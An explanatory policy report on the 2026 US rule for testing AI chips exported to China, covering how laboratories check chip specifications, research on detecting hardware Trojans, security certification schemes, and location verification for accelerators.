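The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) took effect on 15 January. Until then, officials presumed they would refuse a licence to send such chips to China or Macau. They now consider applications case by case if the chip is within the two limits and the exporter meets a list of conditions. They can still refuse a licence to an exporter that meets every condition.

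The easier treatment applies only to exports from the United States. Officials still presume refusal for chips shipped to China directly from another country. The H200 and the MI325X are both made in Taiwan, so they must be shipped to the United States first to qualify for it.

#### What the exporter declares

The exporter starts by giving the agency five specifications: TPP, memory bandwidth, interconnect bandwidth, the amount of memory in the package, and the peak power the chip draws at its maximum TPP. If any specification has changed since the model's launch, the exporter must explain why. The explanation could reveal that the chip is a special version for the Chinese market under a familiar name.

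Most of the other declarations are about supply and customers. The exporter must show that the sale will not delay American orders or take up factory capacity that would otherwise serve American customers. It must confirm that the chips are not for military use, describe the buyer's security and customer checks, and list certain foreign customers who will use the chips remotely. It must also commit to having every shipment tested and provide the laboratory's name and address.

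#### Who may do the testing

The laboratory must have its headquarters in the United States and do the testing there. No company with its headquarters or parent in China, or in another country under a US arms embargo, may control it. The laboratory may not own a stake in the exporter, the buyer or anyone else involved in the sale, and may earn nothing from the export except its testing fee. It must have enough expertise to check the specifications.

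The rule does not require laboratories to be accredited or set up a list of approved ones. The exporter picks and pays the laboratory, which gives the laboratory some reason to favor the exporter. The agency's main protection is that it can revoke a laboratory's qualification at any time and for any reason. An exporter that was using the laboratory then loses access to case-by-case review until it notifies the agency of a qualified replacement.

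#### What the laboratory certifies

The laboratory must confirm that TPP, memory bandwidth, interconnect bandwidth and memory capacity are "at or below" the figures in the application. It doesn't have to confirm the fifth figure, peak power. It may test a representative sample from each batch instead of every chip. If it is satisfied, it gives the exporter a certificate, which the exporter must submit to the agency before the chips leave the country.

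The rule does not specify a method for showing that a chip is no better than its description, or a sample size. Two laboratories could therefore do very different amounts of work and issue the same certificate. Laboratories have to rely on their own expertise instead of a written standard, and a buyer or rival could not easily repeat the test to check the result.

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Department of Commerce Revises License Review Policy for Semiconductors Exported to China* (2026), the press release for the rule, describes the testing as verifying the product's "performance and security". But the rule lists only performance figures, so a laboratory could apparently issue the certificate without looking for security flaws.

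#### Testing and the tariff

The testing requirement may also have been meant to help the government collect a share of chip sales to China. In December 2025 President Trump announced that the United States would allow sales of the H200 to China and take 25% of the revenue. The US Constitution prohibits taxes on exports, but the day after the Commerce Department issued the testing rule, the president imposed a 25% tariff on imports of certain advanced chips. Covington (2026), a law firm, concludes that chips made abroad would presumably be subject to the tariff when they entered the country for testing.

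*Unpacking the H200 Export Policy* (2026), by two researchers at the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, suggests that this might be a way around the constitutional problem. The researchers also consider the test an independent check on the application, and it can serve both purposes. But a government interested mainly in the tariff would have little reason to specify a demanding test, which may help explain why the rule is precise about the laboratory's location but vague about its methods.

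CNAS calls the rule's safeguards almost entirely unenforceable, and the Council on Foreign Relations' *The New AI Chip Export Policy to China* uses the same word in its subtitle. But CNAS's detailed objections are mostly to conditions other than the laboratory test. Its researchers doubt that Chinese cloud companies will report customers against their government's wishes, or that an exporter can show its sales take no scarce factory capacity from Americans. The laboratory test is easier to enforce than those conditions because it takes place while the chips are in the United States.

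### What a laboratory can find out

Total processing performance (TPP) is a calculated figure, so a laboratory can't measure it directly. The Bureau of Industry and Security tells exporters to calculate it from the highest speed theoretically possible, which they should assume is the highest value claimed in the manufacturer's manual or brochure. Read literally, this guidance would allow someone to check a chip's TPP from those documents alone. A laboratory that times a program running on the chip measures throughput, which is always lower than the theoretical peak.

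#### Peak and throughput

According to Kinara, a company that makes AI chips, the industry calculates peak speed by multiplying the number of operations that the hardware can do at once by its maximum clock rate. An accelerator with 2,048 multipliers and 2,048 adders running at one gigahertz therefore has a peak of about 4.1 trillion operations a second.

A chip reaches this speed only if every multiplier and adder is busy on every clock cycle. In practice, some of them wait for data from memory or for another part of the chip to finish. Kinara puts the speed of real work at as little as 5 to 10% of the peak for some designs and tasks. Large matrix multiplications suit the hardware almost perfectly, and a well-written one might reach roughly 50 to 80% of the peak on a data-centre GPU. Heat and power also limit speed, because the chip lowers its clock rate when it would otherwise draw too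 much electricity.

Throughput falls so far short of peak that the "at or below" requirement is very easy to meet. Suppose a laboratory's program reaches 60% of peak on an MI325X. The laboratory would measure about 1,570 trillion operations a second, well below the declared 2,615 trillion. Now suppose the exporter supplied a faster version with a peak of 3,146 trillion, which would have a TPP of about 25,200 and be well over the limit. With the same program, the laboratory would measure about 1,890 trillion, which is still well below the declared figure. A laboratory that only compared its measurement with the application would pass both chips.

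#### A benchmark gives a minimum

A benchmark, which is a standard program for comparing speeds, can show that a chip reaches a certain speed. If the program completes 1,500 trillion operations in a second, the chip can do at least that many. But if no program gets above 1,500 trillion, the chip may have reached its true limit, or the programmers may not have found the best way to use it. The firmware may also be limiting the clock speed, and someone could later change the firmware.

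For export control, the government needs to know a chip's maximum performance, but a test shows only that the chip can perform at least as well as measured. Memory tests have the same limitation. A laboratory can fill 141 gigabytes of memory with data and read it back correctly, which proves that the chip has at least that much, but more could be switched off.

A careful tester can still learn quite a lot from a benchmark. In *Investigating the GPU Neural Accelerators on Apple A19/M5*, Zakharko measured 7,500 billion 16-bit matrix operations a second across the five GPU cores of an Apple phone chip. From this, Zakharko estimated that each core does 1,024 such operations per clock cycle, a power of two and so a natural choice for a designer. The 8-bit estimate was less precise because the measured speed was only 1.8 times the 16-bit speed. Zakharko could place it only somewhere below about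 2,048 operations per core per cycle, with caveats.

An estimate per clock cycle is closer to what the government needs, because a laboratory can multiply it by the highest clock rate and the number of cores to get a theoretical peak. The laboratory still has to know that the clock cannot go any higher and that no cores are switched off.

#### Comparing a sample with ordinary chips

The laboratory can also narrow the gap by running the same program on an ordinary MI325X, which it can get because the rule covers only chips that American companies can already buy. If the ordinary chip performs 1,570 trillion operations a second and the export chip performs 1,890 trillion, something is wrong, even though both figures are below the declared peak.

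The comparison should also catch crude substitutions, such as B200s in a shipment of H200s. NVIDIA's newer B200 has a TPP of about 36,000 and a memory bandwidth of about 8,000 gigabytes a second, so almost any competent benchmark would expose the swap. A visual inspection might well do so too, since the B200 has two large dies and the H200 has one. A laboratory can therefore establish quite reliably that a shipment contains the model on the label. This seems to be the most valuable use of the January rule's test, and it provides reasonable protection against smuggling better chips under a licence for worse ones.

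It would not catch a chip that behaves normally in the laboratory and runs faster once somebody loads different firmware in Shanghai.

#### What design documents could add

Design documents could help with that case, because they show where the peak figure comes from. A slide presentation by AMD (2024) on the MI300X, which has the same basic design as the MI325X, gives 4,096 8-bit operations per clock tick for each compute unit, a block of arithmetic circuits. The MI325X has 304 compute units and a maximum clock rate of 2.1 gigahertz:

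304 × 4,096 × 2.1 billion ≈ 2,615 trillion operations a second.

This agrees with the data sheet. If the clock ran at about 2.108 gigahertz instead of 2.1, the TPP would reach the limit of 21,000. No ordinary benchmark is precise enough to rule out a difference of eight megahertz, but a laboratory could measure the clock directly.

The number of compute units could matter more. Each of the chip's eight computing dies has 40 units, but AMD enables only 38 because a few usually have manufacturing defects. If all 320 units worked and someone enabled them, the TPP would be about 22,000 at the same clock rate. Whether this is possible depends on how AMD disables the spare units. A designer can burn out a fuse on the chip, which is permanent, or use a firmware setting, which may be reversible.

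A laboratory with the design documents could check which method the designer used to limit performance, what sets the maximum clock rate and who must approve new firmware. It could then try to raise the clock rate or enable the spare units. If it failed, that would be much better evidence of the chip's maximum performance than a slow benchmark result.

The same approach works for memory bandwidth. The MI325X exchanges 8,192 bits with its memory 6 billion times a second, or 6,144 gigabytes a second. Its memory would have to run about 6% faster to reach the limit of 6,500. Memory of this type is often rated for higher speeds than that, so the laboratory would want to know what prevents the chip from using them.

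The documents come from the designer and could be wrong or incomplete. Checking them against the chip itself would take far more work than running a benchmark. But a company would have to falsify its own engineering records to mislead the laboratory, which is riskier than leaving a convenient setting in the firmware. The January rule does not require exporters to provide design documents, although a laboratory could presumably refuse to certify a chip without them.

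### How many chips to test

The laboratory also has to decide how many chips to take from each batch. Suppose that it picks n chips at random and they all pass. If a fraction p of the batch is bad, the chance of picking only good chips is about (1 − p)<sup>n</sup>, as long as the sample is a small part of the batch. To find the largest p that is still reasonably plausible, statisticians usually set this chance at 5%:

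(1 − p)<sup>n</sup> = 0.05

For small p, the solution is close to p = 3/n because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. Statisticians call this the rule of three. If 300 chips all pass, the laboratory can be 95% confident that no more than about 1% of the batch is bad.

Tom's Hardware mentions a report that NVIDIA was preparing 82,000 GPUs for China within two weeks of the president's announcement. The following calculation assumes that they all shipped in one batch.

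| Chips tested, with no failures | Upper bound on the share of bad chips | Bad chips that could remain in 82,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% | 7,800 |
| 100 | 3.0% | 2,400 |
| 300 | 1.0% | 800 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 80 |

These are upper bounds, and if the supplier is honest, the true number of bad chips is very probably zero. However, a sample of 30 could easily miss several thousand bad chips. Making the bound ten times smaller takes ten times as many tests, so the laboratory can never run enough of them to get it very close to zero. If the batch contained only one bad chip, the laboratory would have to test 95% of the chips to have a 95% chance of finding it.

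The arithmetic holds only if the laboratory chooses the chips. If the exporter chose them, it could supply 300 compliant ones and the laboratory would learn nothing about the rest. The January rule correctly has the laboratory pick the sample. The laboratory should also draw chips from every pallet and production run, because a dishonest exporter would probably put the noncompliant ones where they were hardest to reach.

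The calculation also assumes that the test always detects a bad chip. If it detects only half of them, the bound doubles to 6/n. If it can't detect them at all, as with chips that speed up only after new firmware is installed, testing all 82,000 chips would be no better than testing one.

The right sample size therefore depends on which problem the laboratory is looking for. A design that can run faster than declared is the same in every chip of the model, so the laboratory should test a few chips thoroughly. Substituted chips may be only a small part of the shipment, so a quick test of several hundred chips would be more useful for finding them. A sensible method would probably combine the two. A rule that set only a sample size would leave the laboratory to choose the test method, which matters more than the sample size.

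The laboratory could have to test many chips if sales grew substantially. CNAS estimated that NVIDIA had sold about two million H200s, about 85% of them in the United States. Under the 50% cap, China could therefore buy up to 850,000. If these shipped in batches of 10,000 and the laboratory tested 300 from each, it would test about 25,500 chips. Testing that many would be a lot of work but possible, especially since servers hold eight GPUs and a laboratory could test many at once.

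### Exports of the H200 in 2026

Very few chips went through the process in its first months. In February 2026, David Peters, a Commerce Department official, told a House committee that, as he understood it, the department had approved no H200 sales to China. Tom's Hardware reported his answer and noted that it came nearly three months after the president's announcement.

The Chinese government was discouraging purchases at the same time. CNAS reported in January that customs authorities had told their agents not to allow H200s into the country. Officials also told technology companies not to buy them "unless necessary". According to Tom's Hardware, Beijing then limited purchases to "special circumstances", which seemed to mean university research laboratories. The government wanted Chinese companies to buy Chinese chips, but also wanted its AI developers to keep up with American competitors.

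By July the Commerce Department had approved about ten Chinese companies as buyers, including Tencent and ByteDance. Under Secretary Jeffrey Kessler told Congress that only a "trivial" quantity of H200s or equivalent chips had shipped (Quaggin, 2026, *US says Nvidia’s H200 exports to China remain ‘trivial’ despite approvals*).

On 21 August, *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) reported deliveries to ByteDance and Tencent. Kessler had already mentioned a few shipments to mainland China and Hong Kong, so these were probably the first under Chinese import licences, not the first overall. Each company's American licence was understood to allow up to 100,000 chips, but most had to stay outside the mainland.

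According to Eastland, NVIDIA announced on its November earnings call that it had stopped selling licensed H200s. The company told investors to expect no revenue from China, although its weaker chips had brought in $2.4 billion there in the quarter ending in October.

A chip had to get past several barriers besides the laboratory test, and the timing suggests that they mattered more, so the test should not be credited or blamed for this record.

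| Barrier | Who controlled it | What is known about its effect |
|---|---|---|
| Export licence | US Commerce Department | No approvals by February; about ten buyers approved by July |
| Laboratory test | The exporter's chosen laboratory | No reported failures or delays |
| Import tariff | US government | Added 25% to the value on entry for testing |
| Import permission | Chinese government | Customs refused entry in January; case-by-case licences by August |

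The department had not approved any exports in February, so the test cannot have been stopping them then. Exporters submit the laboratory's certificate only before shipping, so a company had little reason to pay for testing until it had a licence. Licensing was slow partly because the conditions were hard to meet. CNAS doubted that NVIDIA could honestly certify that the H200 took no capacity from American customers, because the chip is made with the same TSMC process as NVIDIA's newer chips and TSMC had far more orders for advanced chips than it could fill.

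By July, about ten buyers had American approval but hardly any chips were moving, so American licensing explains less of the low deliveries after that. China's import policy is the most likely reason. Covington had warned in January that Chinese regulators might block many of the exports that American regulators allowed, and deliveries to ByteDance and Tencent followed once Beijing began issuing import licences. The testing and the tariff may also have delayed the chips and made them more expensive, but the companies have not published figures showing by how much.

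It is less clear why NVIDIA stopped in November. Its sales of weaker chips show that it could still do business in the region, and a laboratory test that its H200s should have passed easily seems an unlikely reason to give up its other sales there. Nobody appears to have reported a laboratory rejecting a shipment, or even which laboratories did the testing. With so few shipments, an absence of failures would be weak evidence either way about whether the test works.

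## Testing for hidden circuits and weak security

Laboratories that test AI chips bound for China have to check speed and memory, but not security. Checking security would be much harder than measuring speed or radio emissions. A hidden circuit may do nothing until somebody activates it, and whoever added it will have tried to make it hard to find.

A hardware Trojan is a malicious change to a chip's circuits. To certify that a chip is secure, a laboratory would have to show both that the chip has no Trojan and that its legitimate circuits and firmware resist attack. A chip built exactly as its designer intended can still have a flaw that lets one cloud customer read another's data.

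### Where someone could alter a circuit

A supplier, an employee or someone who had tampered with the design software could add a Trojan, or hidden function, during design. Suppliers have this opportunity because a large chip includes ready-made blocks from other companies.

The designer then sends the foundry a layout file, which gives the position of every transistor and wire. According to *Hardware Trojans from Invisible Inversions* (Dorschel, Walendy and colleagues, 2026), an outsider could change this file in transit, or a single foundry employee could change it on arrival. Foundry staff could also alter the masks (the stencils used to print the circuits) or the manufacturing process.

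A laboratory that compares a finished chip with its layout file can find only changes made after the file was finished. Dorschel and colleagues assume that the finished design is honest, which is reasonable for a company checking its foundry. But the FCC distrusts HiSilicon as a designer, and a HiSilicon chip could match its layout file and still contain something harmful. To rule that out, a laboratory would have to review the design itself and work out the purpose of every part.

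### Three ways to inspect a chip

The cheapest method is a functional test, in which the laboratory gives the chip inputs and checks the outputs. This finds ordinary faults well but can easily miss a Trojan with a rare trigger. If a hidden circuit responds only to one 64-bit number, there are 2<sup>64</sup>, or about 1.8 × 10<sup>19</sup>, possibilities, and trying them all at a billion per second would take about 585 years.

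A laboratory can also measure the chip's power consumption or the time its signals take, because extra circuits slightly change both. It needs a trustworthy chip for comparison, which it won't have if every unit contains the same Trojan. Small circuits are also hard to detect among the normal differences between chips. *Two Countermeasures Against Hardware Trojans Exploiting Non-Zero Aliasing Probability of BIST* (2015) reports that such measurements can typically detect only Trojans that are at most three to four orders of magnitude smaller than the whole design. NVIDIA's H100 has 80 billion transistors, so a hidden circuit of eight million, compared with about three million in Intel's entire original Pentium processor, could be near the limit of detection. A laboratory could detect smaller circuits by running one part of the chip at a time.

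The most direct method is to photograph the circuits. X-rays can image them without damaging the chip, but doing so at the necessary resolution has so far required a particle accelerator. Infrared light can't show the smallest structures. In practice, technicians grind or etch the chip away until the transistors are exposed, then photograph them with an electron microscope. This destroys the chip, so the laboratory has to assume that the chips it did not open are the same. That assumption is fair if a Trojan is in the masks, because every chip made with them would contain it, but less so if the foundry altered only one batch.

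### The 2023 imaging study

In *Red Team vs. Blue Team*, Puschner, Moos and colleagues (2023) tried the imaging method on four real chips made on 90-, 65-, 40- and 28-nanometre processes. A smaller number means a newer generation with smaller features.

A digital chip consists largely of standard cells, small ready-made circuits that each do a simple job such as inverting a signal. A foundry's library typically has hundreds of types. The researchers changed the layout files in a few places so that they no longer matched the unmodified chips, then tried to find the differences. This tests the same skill as checking sabotaged chips and is much cheaper than manufacturing them.

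Software cut out the image of each cell and compared it with an example of the cell type listed in the file. If the overall comparison was inconclusive, the software compared the vias, tiny vertical connections that appear as bright dots.

The researchers replaced six cells in each layout with cells of another type. The table shows their results, as Dorschel and colleagues report them, and those of a newer method that Dorschel's team tried on the same images.

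| Process | Found in 2023 (of 6) | False alarms in 2023 | Found in 2026 (of 6) | False alarms in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90 nm | 6 | 136 | 6 | 30 |
| 65 nm | 6 | 6 | 6 | More than 5,000 |
| 40 nm | 6 | 11 | 6 | 16 |
| 28 nm | 3 | 343 | 6 | 91 |

The 2023 method found 21 of the 24 replaced cells and raised 496 false alarms. Electronics For You reports that the team examined more than 1.5 million cells, so about one in 3,000 caused a false alarm. That is a good rate, but the analysts still had to dismiss about 24 false alarms for every real change.

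Six changes per chip is a small sample. A method that misses about 15% of such changes could still have found all 18 in the three older chips, by the same reasoning as the rule of three. For the 28-nanometre chip, the true miss rate could plausibly be between about 12% and 88%.

### Look-alike cells and newer processes

The 2023 study left open whether the 28-nanometre chip was harder because the photographs were worse or because its cells looked more alike. To find out, Dorschel and colleagues combined up to 50 images of each cell type to remove most of the noise. They then compared the via positions of different cell types on a scale where 1 means an identical pattern.

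The photographs of the 28-nanometre cells were worse, but the cells were also more alike. Pairs of cells with different functions had an average similarity of 0.5 in the 28-nanometre library, compared with 0.35 to 0.37 in the three older libraries. The 28-nanometre library had five pairs with identical patterns, while the 90- and 40-nanometre libraries had one each. Most of these pairs were logical opposites, such as a cell that passes a signal on and one that inverts it. A sharper image of the same kind would not help much to tell them apart, since their vias are in the same places.

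The newer method's perfect score is weak evidence that it would catch a skilled attacker, because the 2023 team had not deliberately chosen look-alike cells. When Dorschel and colleagues simulated swaps within the five identical pairs, their method missed a large share of them. They also altered the design of a small processor, without manufacturing it, so that it ignored its limits on what each program may access. The 28-nanometre version needed only two swaps.

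A designer can avoid the look-alike cells. When the researchers barred the nine cell types in the five identical pairs from their 28-nanometre design, its area grew by 0.013%, and timing and power changed by less than 0.05%. An attacker could still insert one of the barred cells, but it would no longer resemble the cell it replaced. A certification rule could reasonably require designers to do this, because it has almost no effect on the design's area, timing or power and makes the laboratory's work much more reliable.

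This would not stop a foundry willing to alter its process. Changes to the doping, the impurities that give silicon its electrical properties, can affect how a circuit behaves without changing its layout. Special imaging can reveal some of these changes, but Dorschel and colleagues expect imaging a whole die to be expensive and difficult. They write that no defence is practical against an attacker with essentially unlimited control of manufacturing.

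Research on newer processes has dealt more with prevention. In *Trojan Insertion versus Layout Defenses for Modern ICs*, four teams totalling 23 chip designers tried to protect 7-nanometre layouts against three experts who kept inventing ways to insert Trojans. Even the best layouts still had some exploitable weaknesses. The exercise took place before manufacture, so it doesn't show how many changes a microscope would have found. No public study seems to have repeated the 2023 experiment on a finished chip from the 4- and 5-nanometre generation used for many accelerators. Dorschel and colleagues expect look-alikes to become more common as features shrink, but they base this prediction on a single 28-nanometre library.

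### An accelerator with 80 billion transistors

If half of an H100's 80 billion transistors were in standard cells of ten transistors each, the chip would have four billion cells. At the rate of one false alarm per 3,000 cells from the 2023 results, the laboratory would get roughly 1.3 million false alarms. An analyst who spent a minute on each would need about 22,000 hours, or 11 years of full-time work.

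Photographing the die would also be slow. It measures 814 square millimetres, so at five nanometres per pixel, an image of one layer would have about 33 trillion pixels. A microscope that recorded ten million pixels a second would take 38 days to capture that image.

These costs are high but not prohibitive, because there are only a few leading accelerator designs and each brings in billions of dollars. A laboratory could also use several microscopes and better software. The missed changes are a more serious problem, because extra staff can dismiss false alarms faster but can't find a change that doesn't show in the image.

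A laboratory could honestly certify only that it compared certain samples with the layout file, at a stated resolution, and found no unexplained differences. That would still be useful, since it would force an attacker to use subtler methods. But because inspection is this limited, the FCC is probably right, for now, not to rely on it to clear a chip from a designer the agency distrusts.

### Common Criteria

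Existing security certificates mostly cover the second claim, that a product's legitimate parts resist attack. Four schemes could apply to an accelerator.

| Scheme | What it attests | What it covers | How long it lasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common Criteria, under the EU scheme | The product met its stated security requirements and withstood a set level of attack | The evaluated version and configuration | Normally up to five years |
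| FIPS 140-3 | The cryptographic module meets US and Canadian requirements | The validated version of that module | Normally five years |
| EU Cyber Resilience Act | The product meets the EU's legal cybersecurity requirements | The product type | No fixed term for the manufacturer's own declaration |
| Open Compute Project S.A.F.E. | An approved firm reviewed the product's security | One product with one firmware release | Until the firmware changes |

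Common Criteria is an international standard for evaluating the security of computer products. The supplier writes a "security target" that lists what the product protects, which threats it should withstand and which functions provide the protection. An approved laboratory then examines the design documents, repeats some of the supplier's tests and tries to break in.

The laboratory rates an attack by the time, expertise, inside knowledge, access and equipment it requires. A product passes at a high level if the only successful attacks would take experts months with rare equipment. This rating is more informative than simply calling the product secure, but it depends on which attack methods the evaluators know. It also covers only what the security target includes, so a supplier could have an accelerator's start-up process evaluated and leave out the barriers between customers who share the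 chip.

The EU has had its own version of Common Criteria, called EUCC, since February 2025. It is voluntary and has two levels, "substantial" and "high". Common Criteria laboratories have long evaluated bank-card and passport chips at demanding levels, and they may also inspect the sites where companies design and make the chips. These inspections make tampering less likely, which helps where imaging is unreliable. However, a bank-card chip is tiny and has one job, so evaluating a whole accelerator as thoroughly would be a far larger task.

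### FIPS 140-3 and its queue

FIPS 140-3 is the US standard for cryptographic modules, the parts of a product that encrypt data, check signatures and store keys. US federal agencies must use validated modules when they protect sensitive information with cryptography. Vendors can still sell unvalidated modules to other customers. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) runs the validation programme with a Canadian agency.

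At least one AI accelerator has a FIPS certificate. Corsec's *NVIDIA FIPS Validates H100 Tensor Core GPU*, an announcement by the consultancy that helped NVIDIA, reports that the H100 passed at Level 2 of four and holds certificate 5446. Level 2 requires, among other things, that physical tampering leave visible evidence. The certificate concerns the GPU's cryptography. NIST does not check the matrix circuits for Trojans, so the certificate is not evidence that those circuits are Trojan-free.

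NVIDIA probably waited about 29 months for the H100's certificate, and received it nearly four years after the chip went on sale. The *FIPS 140 IUT snapshot* from sec-certs, a website that archives the programme's lists, dates the start of testing to 22 February 2024. atsec's *Cryptographic Testing* dates certificate 5445, the one just before the H100's, to 28 July 2026. If certification had been a condition of sale, the chip would have been obsolete by the time it went on sale. A mandatory programme would presumably have more staff, and NVIDIA would have started earlier, but the delay would still be a serious problem for a product that its maker replaces every year or two.

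NIST's *Certificate #5445* expires on 27 July 2031, and the H100's certificate presumably lasts about as long. A supplier may advertise a product as compliant only while it uses the validated version of the module. NIST (2025) also notes that the programme has not tested the products' reliability and offers no warranty.

The queue for NIST's part of the work has become much shorter. An Amazon module that joined it in May 2025 spent 301 days in the first waiting stage, according to sec-certs' *FIPS 140 MIP entry*. Sec-certs records that a module in NVIDIA's newer Vera processor waited only 22 days in August and September 2026, although reviewers were still working on it on 6 November. The number of modules at NIST fell from 281 in February, according to sec-certs' *FIPS 140 MIP snapshot* (2026), to 183 on 23 November.

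NIST's *Modules In Process List* (2026), the source of the November figure, shows 12 modules waiting for review. Eight had waited less than four weeks. The other four, all storage drives from SK hynix companies, had waited since 2025. NIST may not be at fault for the delay, because a review starts only after the laboratory has paid a fee.

Certification can take a long time even when the wait for review is short. Archer (2026) reports in *CryptoComply 140-3 FIPS Provider with PQC Submitted to CMVP* that SafeLogic submitted a software module on 19 May 2026. Six months later, NIST was still resolving comments on it. Laboratory testing comes before submission, and NIST's *IUT List* (2026) included another 226 modules at that stage on 28 November, some of them there since March 2024. NIST doesn't know when the laboratories will finish, and some suppliers may have put their projects aside.

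The programme's earlier attempt to clear its backlog is a warning for AI chip certification. In June 2024 it began issuing interim certificates, which, according to atsec's *Final Call to Submit for Interim Validation*, last two years and give less assurance because the review is less rigorous. atsec thought the queue had improved a lot by late 2024, but Lawlor (2025) reported that the measure had not significantly shortened waiting times. Lawlor estimated that the whole programme had about 15 staff. A regulator with too few reviewers will be tempted to review less carefully, especially if companies can't sell their products until it finishes.

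### The Cyber Resilience Act

The European Union's *Cyber Resilience Act* (2024) will make cybersecurity a condition of sale for most hardware and software that can connect to a device or network. Manufacturers will need to show that a product meets the Act's requirements before attaching the CE mark. The duty to report actively exploited flaws and severe incidents began on 11 September 2026. The whole Act takes effect on 11 December 2027, according to pi3g's *What does the CRA (cyber resilience act) apply to?*

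The Act covers components that companies sell separately, according to the definition quoted in the European Commission's *Annex I Important Products with Digital Elements* (2025). An accelerator board should therefore need to comply even if its buyer builds it into a server. The Act will be the closest thing to pre-market security certification for AI accelerators in a large market, although it was not written with them in mind.

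For most products, the manufacturer may do the assessment itself. The rules are stricter for "important" products, and the European Union (2024) puts microprocessors "with security-related functionalities" in Class I, the lower of two classes. *EU Cyber Resilience Act 101* explains that a Class I product needs an outside assessment only if the manufacturer has neither followed the harmonised standards nor obtained a European cybersecurity certificate, such as EUCC, at the "substantial" level. Class II products, which include tamper-resistant microprocessors, always need one.

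It is unclear which route an accelerator would take. The H100 has security functions, including encryption that protects a customer's data from the cloud provider. But the Act classifies products by their core functionality, and an accelerator's is matrix arithmetic. A manufacturer could therefore argue that its chip is an ordinary product and assess it without a third party. Even if the authorities put the chip in Class I, the manufacturer could still avoid third-party assessment by following the standards. European law will therefore probably let NVIDIA vouch for the security of its own accelerators, much as American law lets it vouch for their radio emissions.

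The manufacturer must also deal with newly discovered flaws for a support period, normally at least five years. This requirement is sensible because a laboratory can't test for attacks that nobody has invented yet.

### Reviews for data-centre buyers

Large buyers of data-centre hardware use private security reviews as well as government schemes. They used to commission their own audits of suppliers' products, and Microsoft says each company typically kept the results to itself. In 2023, Microsoft and Google therefore worked with the Open Compute Project, an industry group that shares hardware designs, to create a common review programme called S.A.F.E. (Security Appraisal Framework and Enablement). *OCP S.A.F.E. Program* lists GPUs and accelerators among the devices that need this kind of assurance.

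Kondziela, Dragusin and Anderson (2025), in *OCP S.A.F.E. How-to*, describe the process from the viewpoint of NCC Group, a company that does the reviews. The supplier hands over technical documents, circuit diagrams and access to its engineers. The reviewers first write or check a threat model, an account of who might attack the device and how. They then work within one of three scopes, each of which includes the one before:

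- Scope 1 looks for flaws in a component's firmware, including its source code.
- Scope 2 adds the way components interact, such as whether one trusts another too readily.
- Scope 3 adds physical attacks, such as disturbing a chip's power supply to make it skip a check.

In one recent Scope 3 review, the reviewers quickly showed that an attacker could plausibly bypass a device's check on its own firmware. A functional test or document review might well have missed this weakness.

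S.A.F.E. reviews do not give products a pass or fail. The supplier gets a detailed report, fixes what it chooses to and can ask for a retest. It needs a short report, which may list unfixed problems, to claim endorsement. The supplier decides whether to publish this report, so it can keep an embarrassing result private. The reviewers can refuse to issue a short report if the supplier withheld too much information.

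This works reasonably well for buyers such as Microsoft, which understand the reports and can refuse to buy a product without one. A customs officer would need a yes-or-no answer, and a small cloud company may have neither the expertise to judge a report nor the bargaining power to demand fixes.

S.A.F.E. suits frequent firmware releases better than FIPS does. For a new release, the supplier gives the reviewers a list of changes to concentrate on. IOActive's *OCP S.A.F.E. Assessments* anticipates 75 to 90% less code review for follow-up releases, though IOActive sells these reviews. The paper also says that Microsoft allows at most 12 months between audits for one type of firmware signing.

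## Requiring control features before a chip may be sold

A regulator could also let companies sell or export an accelerator only if it had a feature that allowed others to check or limit how the owner used it. The idea is attractive because tests before sale cannot show how the buyer will use the chip. A laboratory would only have to confirm that the feature was present and worked, and the feature would later provide evidence of the chip's use in the data centre.

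Most current proposals are meant to stop smuggling. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* cites a Financial Times investigation that found about $1 billion of NVIDIA chips had secretly reached China in three months. Asianet Newsable's *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling* reports that in March 2026 the US Justice Department charged three people with conspiring to smuggle billions of dollars' worth of AI chips to China. Erich Grunewald, a researcher at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), told Transformer that smugglers usually work through a shell company or distributor in a third country such as Malaysia, which imports the chips legally, relabels them and ships them to China. Checking the paperwork when chips leave the United States does little against this method, because the chips are diverted later.

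### How a chip can show where it is

Satellite navigation is a poor way to locate a chip because the signals are too weak to get through the walls of a data centre and are easy to fake. Researchers therefore tend to favour a method that measures delay.

A trusted computer at a known place, called a landmark server, sends the chip a fresh random number. The chip signs the number with a secret key stored inside it and sends the result back. The server checks the signature, which shows which chip replied, and measures how long the exchange took. No signal travels faster than light, so the time sets an upper limit on the distance:

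maximum distance = speed of light × round-trip time ÷ 2

Suppose a chip should be at a data centre in southern Malaysia, and a landmark server in Singapore gets its reply after 4 milliseconds. Light travels about 300 kilometres in a millisecond, so the chip can be no further away than

300 × 4 ÷ 2 = 600 kilometres.

The Chinese island of Hainan is almost 2,000 kilometres from Singapore. A signal would need about 13 milliseconds to go there and back, so the chip is not in Hainan or anywhere else in mainland China.

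The true distance is probably much less than 600 kilometres. Light travels through optical fibre at about two-thirds of its speed in a vacuum, cables rarely run straight, and the chip takes time to sign its reply. Using the speed in fibre would reduce the limit to 400 kilometres. A careful regulator would keep the 600-kilometre limit, because a radio link can be faster than fibre.

The random number prevents the owner from replaying an old answer. The signature prevents another computer near the server from answering for the chip. That computer could pass the question on to a chip in China, but relaying it would add to the delay. The method depends on the key staying secret, since anyone who copied it could answer from anywhere.

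Delays can make a chip seem further away than it is but never nearer, so only a fast reply is strong evidence of its location. A reply that takes 30 milliseconds shows only that the chip is within 4,500 kilometres, a range that includes all of Malaysia and much of China. A slow reply could mean that the chip was smuggled or just that the network was congested. The regulator could repeat the test many times and use the fastest reply, but if the replies stayed slow, somebody would have to visit the site.

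Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026) reports that CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, puts the accuracy of location verification at about 20 miles at best. That is enough to tell Malaysia from China, but not to determine which side of a border a chip is on when it is close to one. It also doesn't identify who is using the chip. TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026) points out that a company can use computing power abroad without importing any components.

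The method seems cheap. IAPS estimated that it would need 100 to 500 new landmark servers at roughly $25,000 a year each, or $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year in total. Researchers have already demonstrated the method on NVIDIA's H100 using ordinary Google cloud servers, so it might not need dedicated ones. Transformer also cites research estimating that the firmware update might cost less than $1 million. IAPS thought a full system could be ready in as little as six months.

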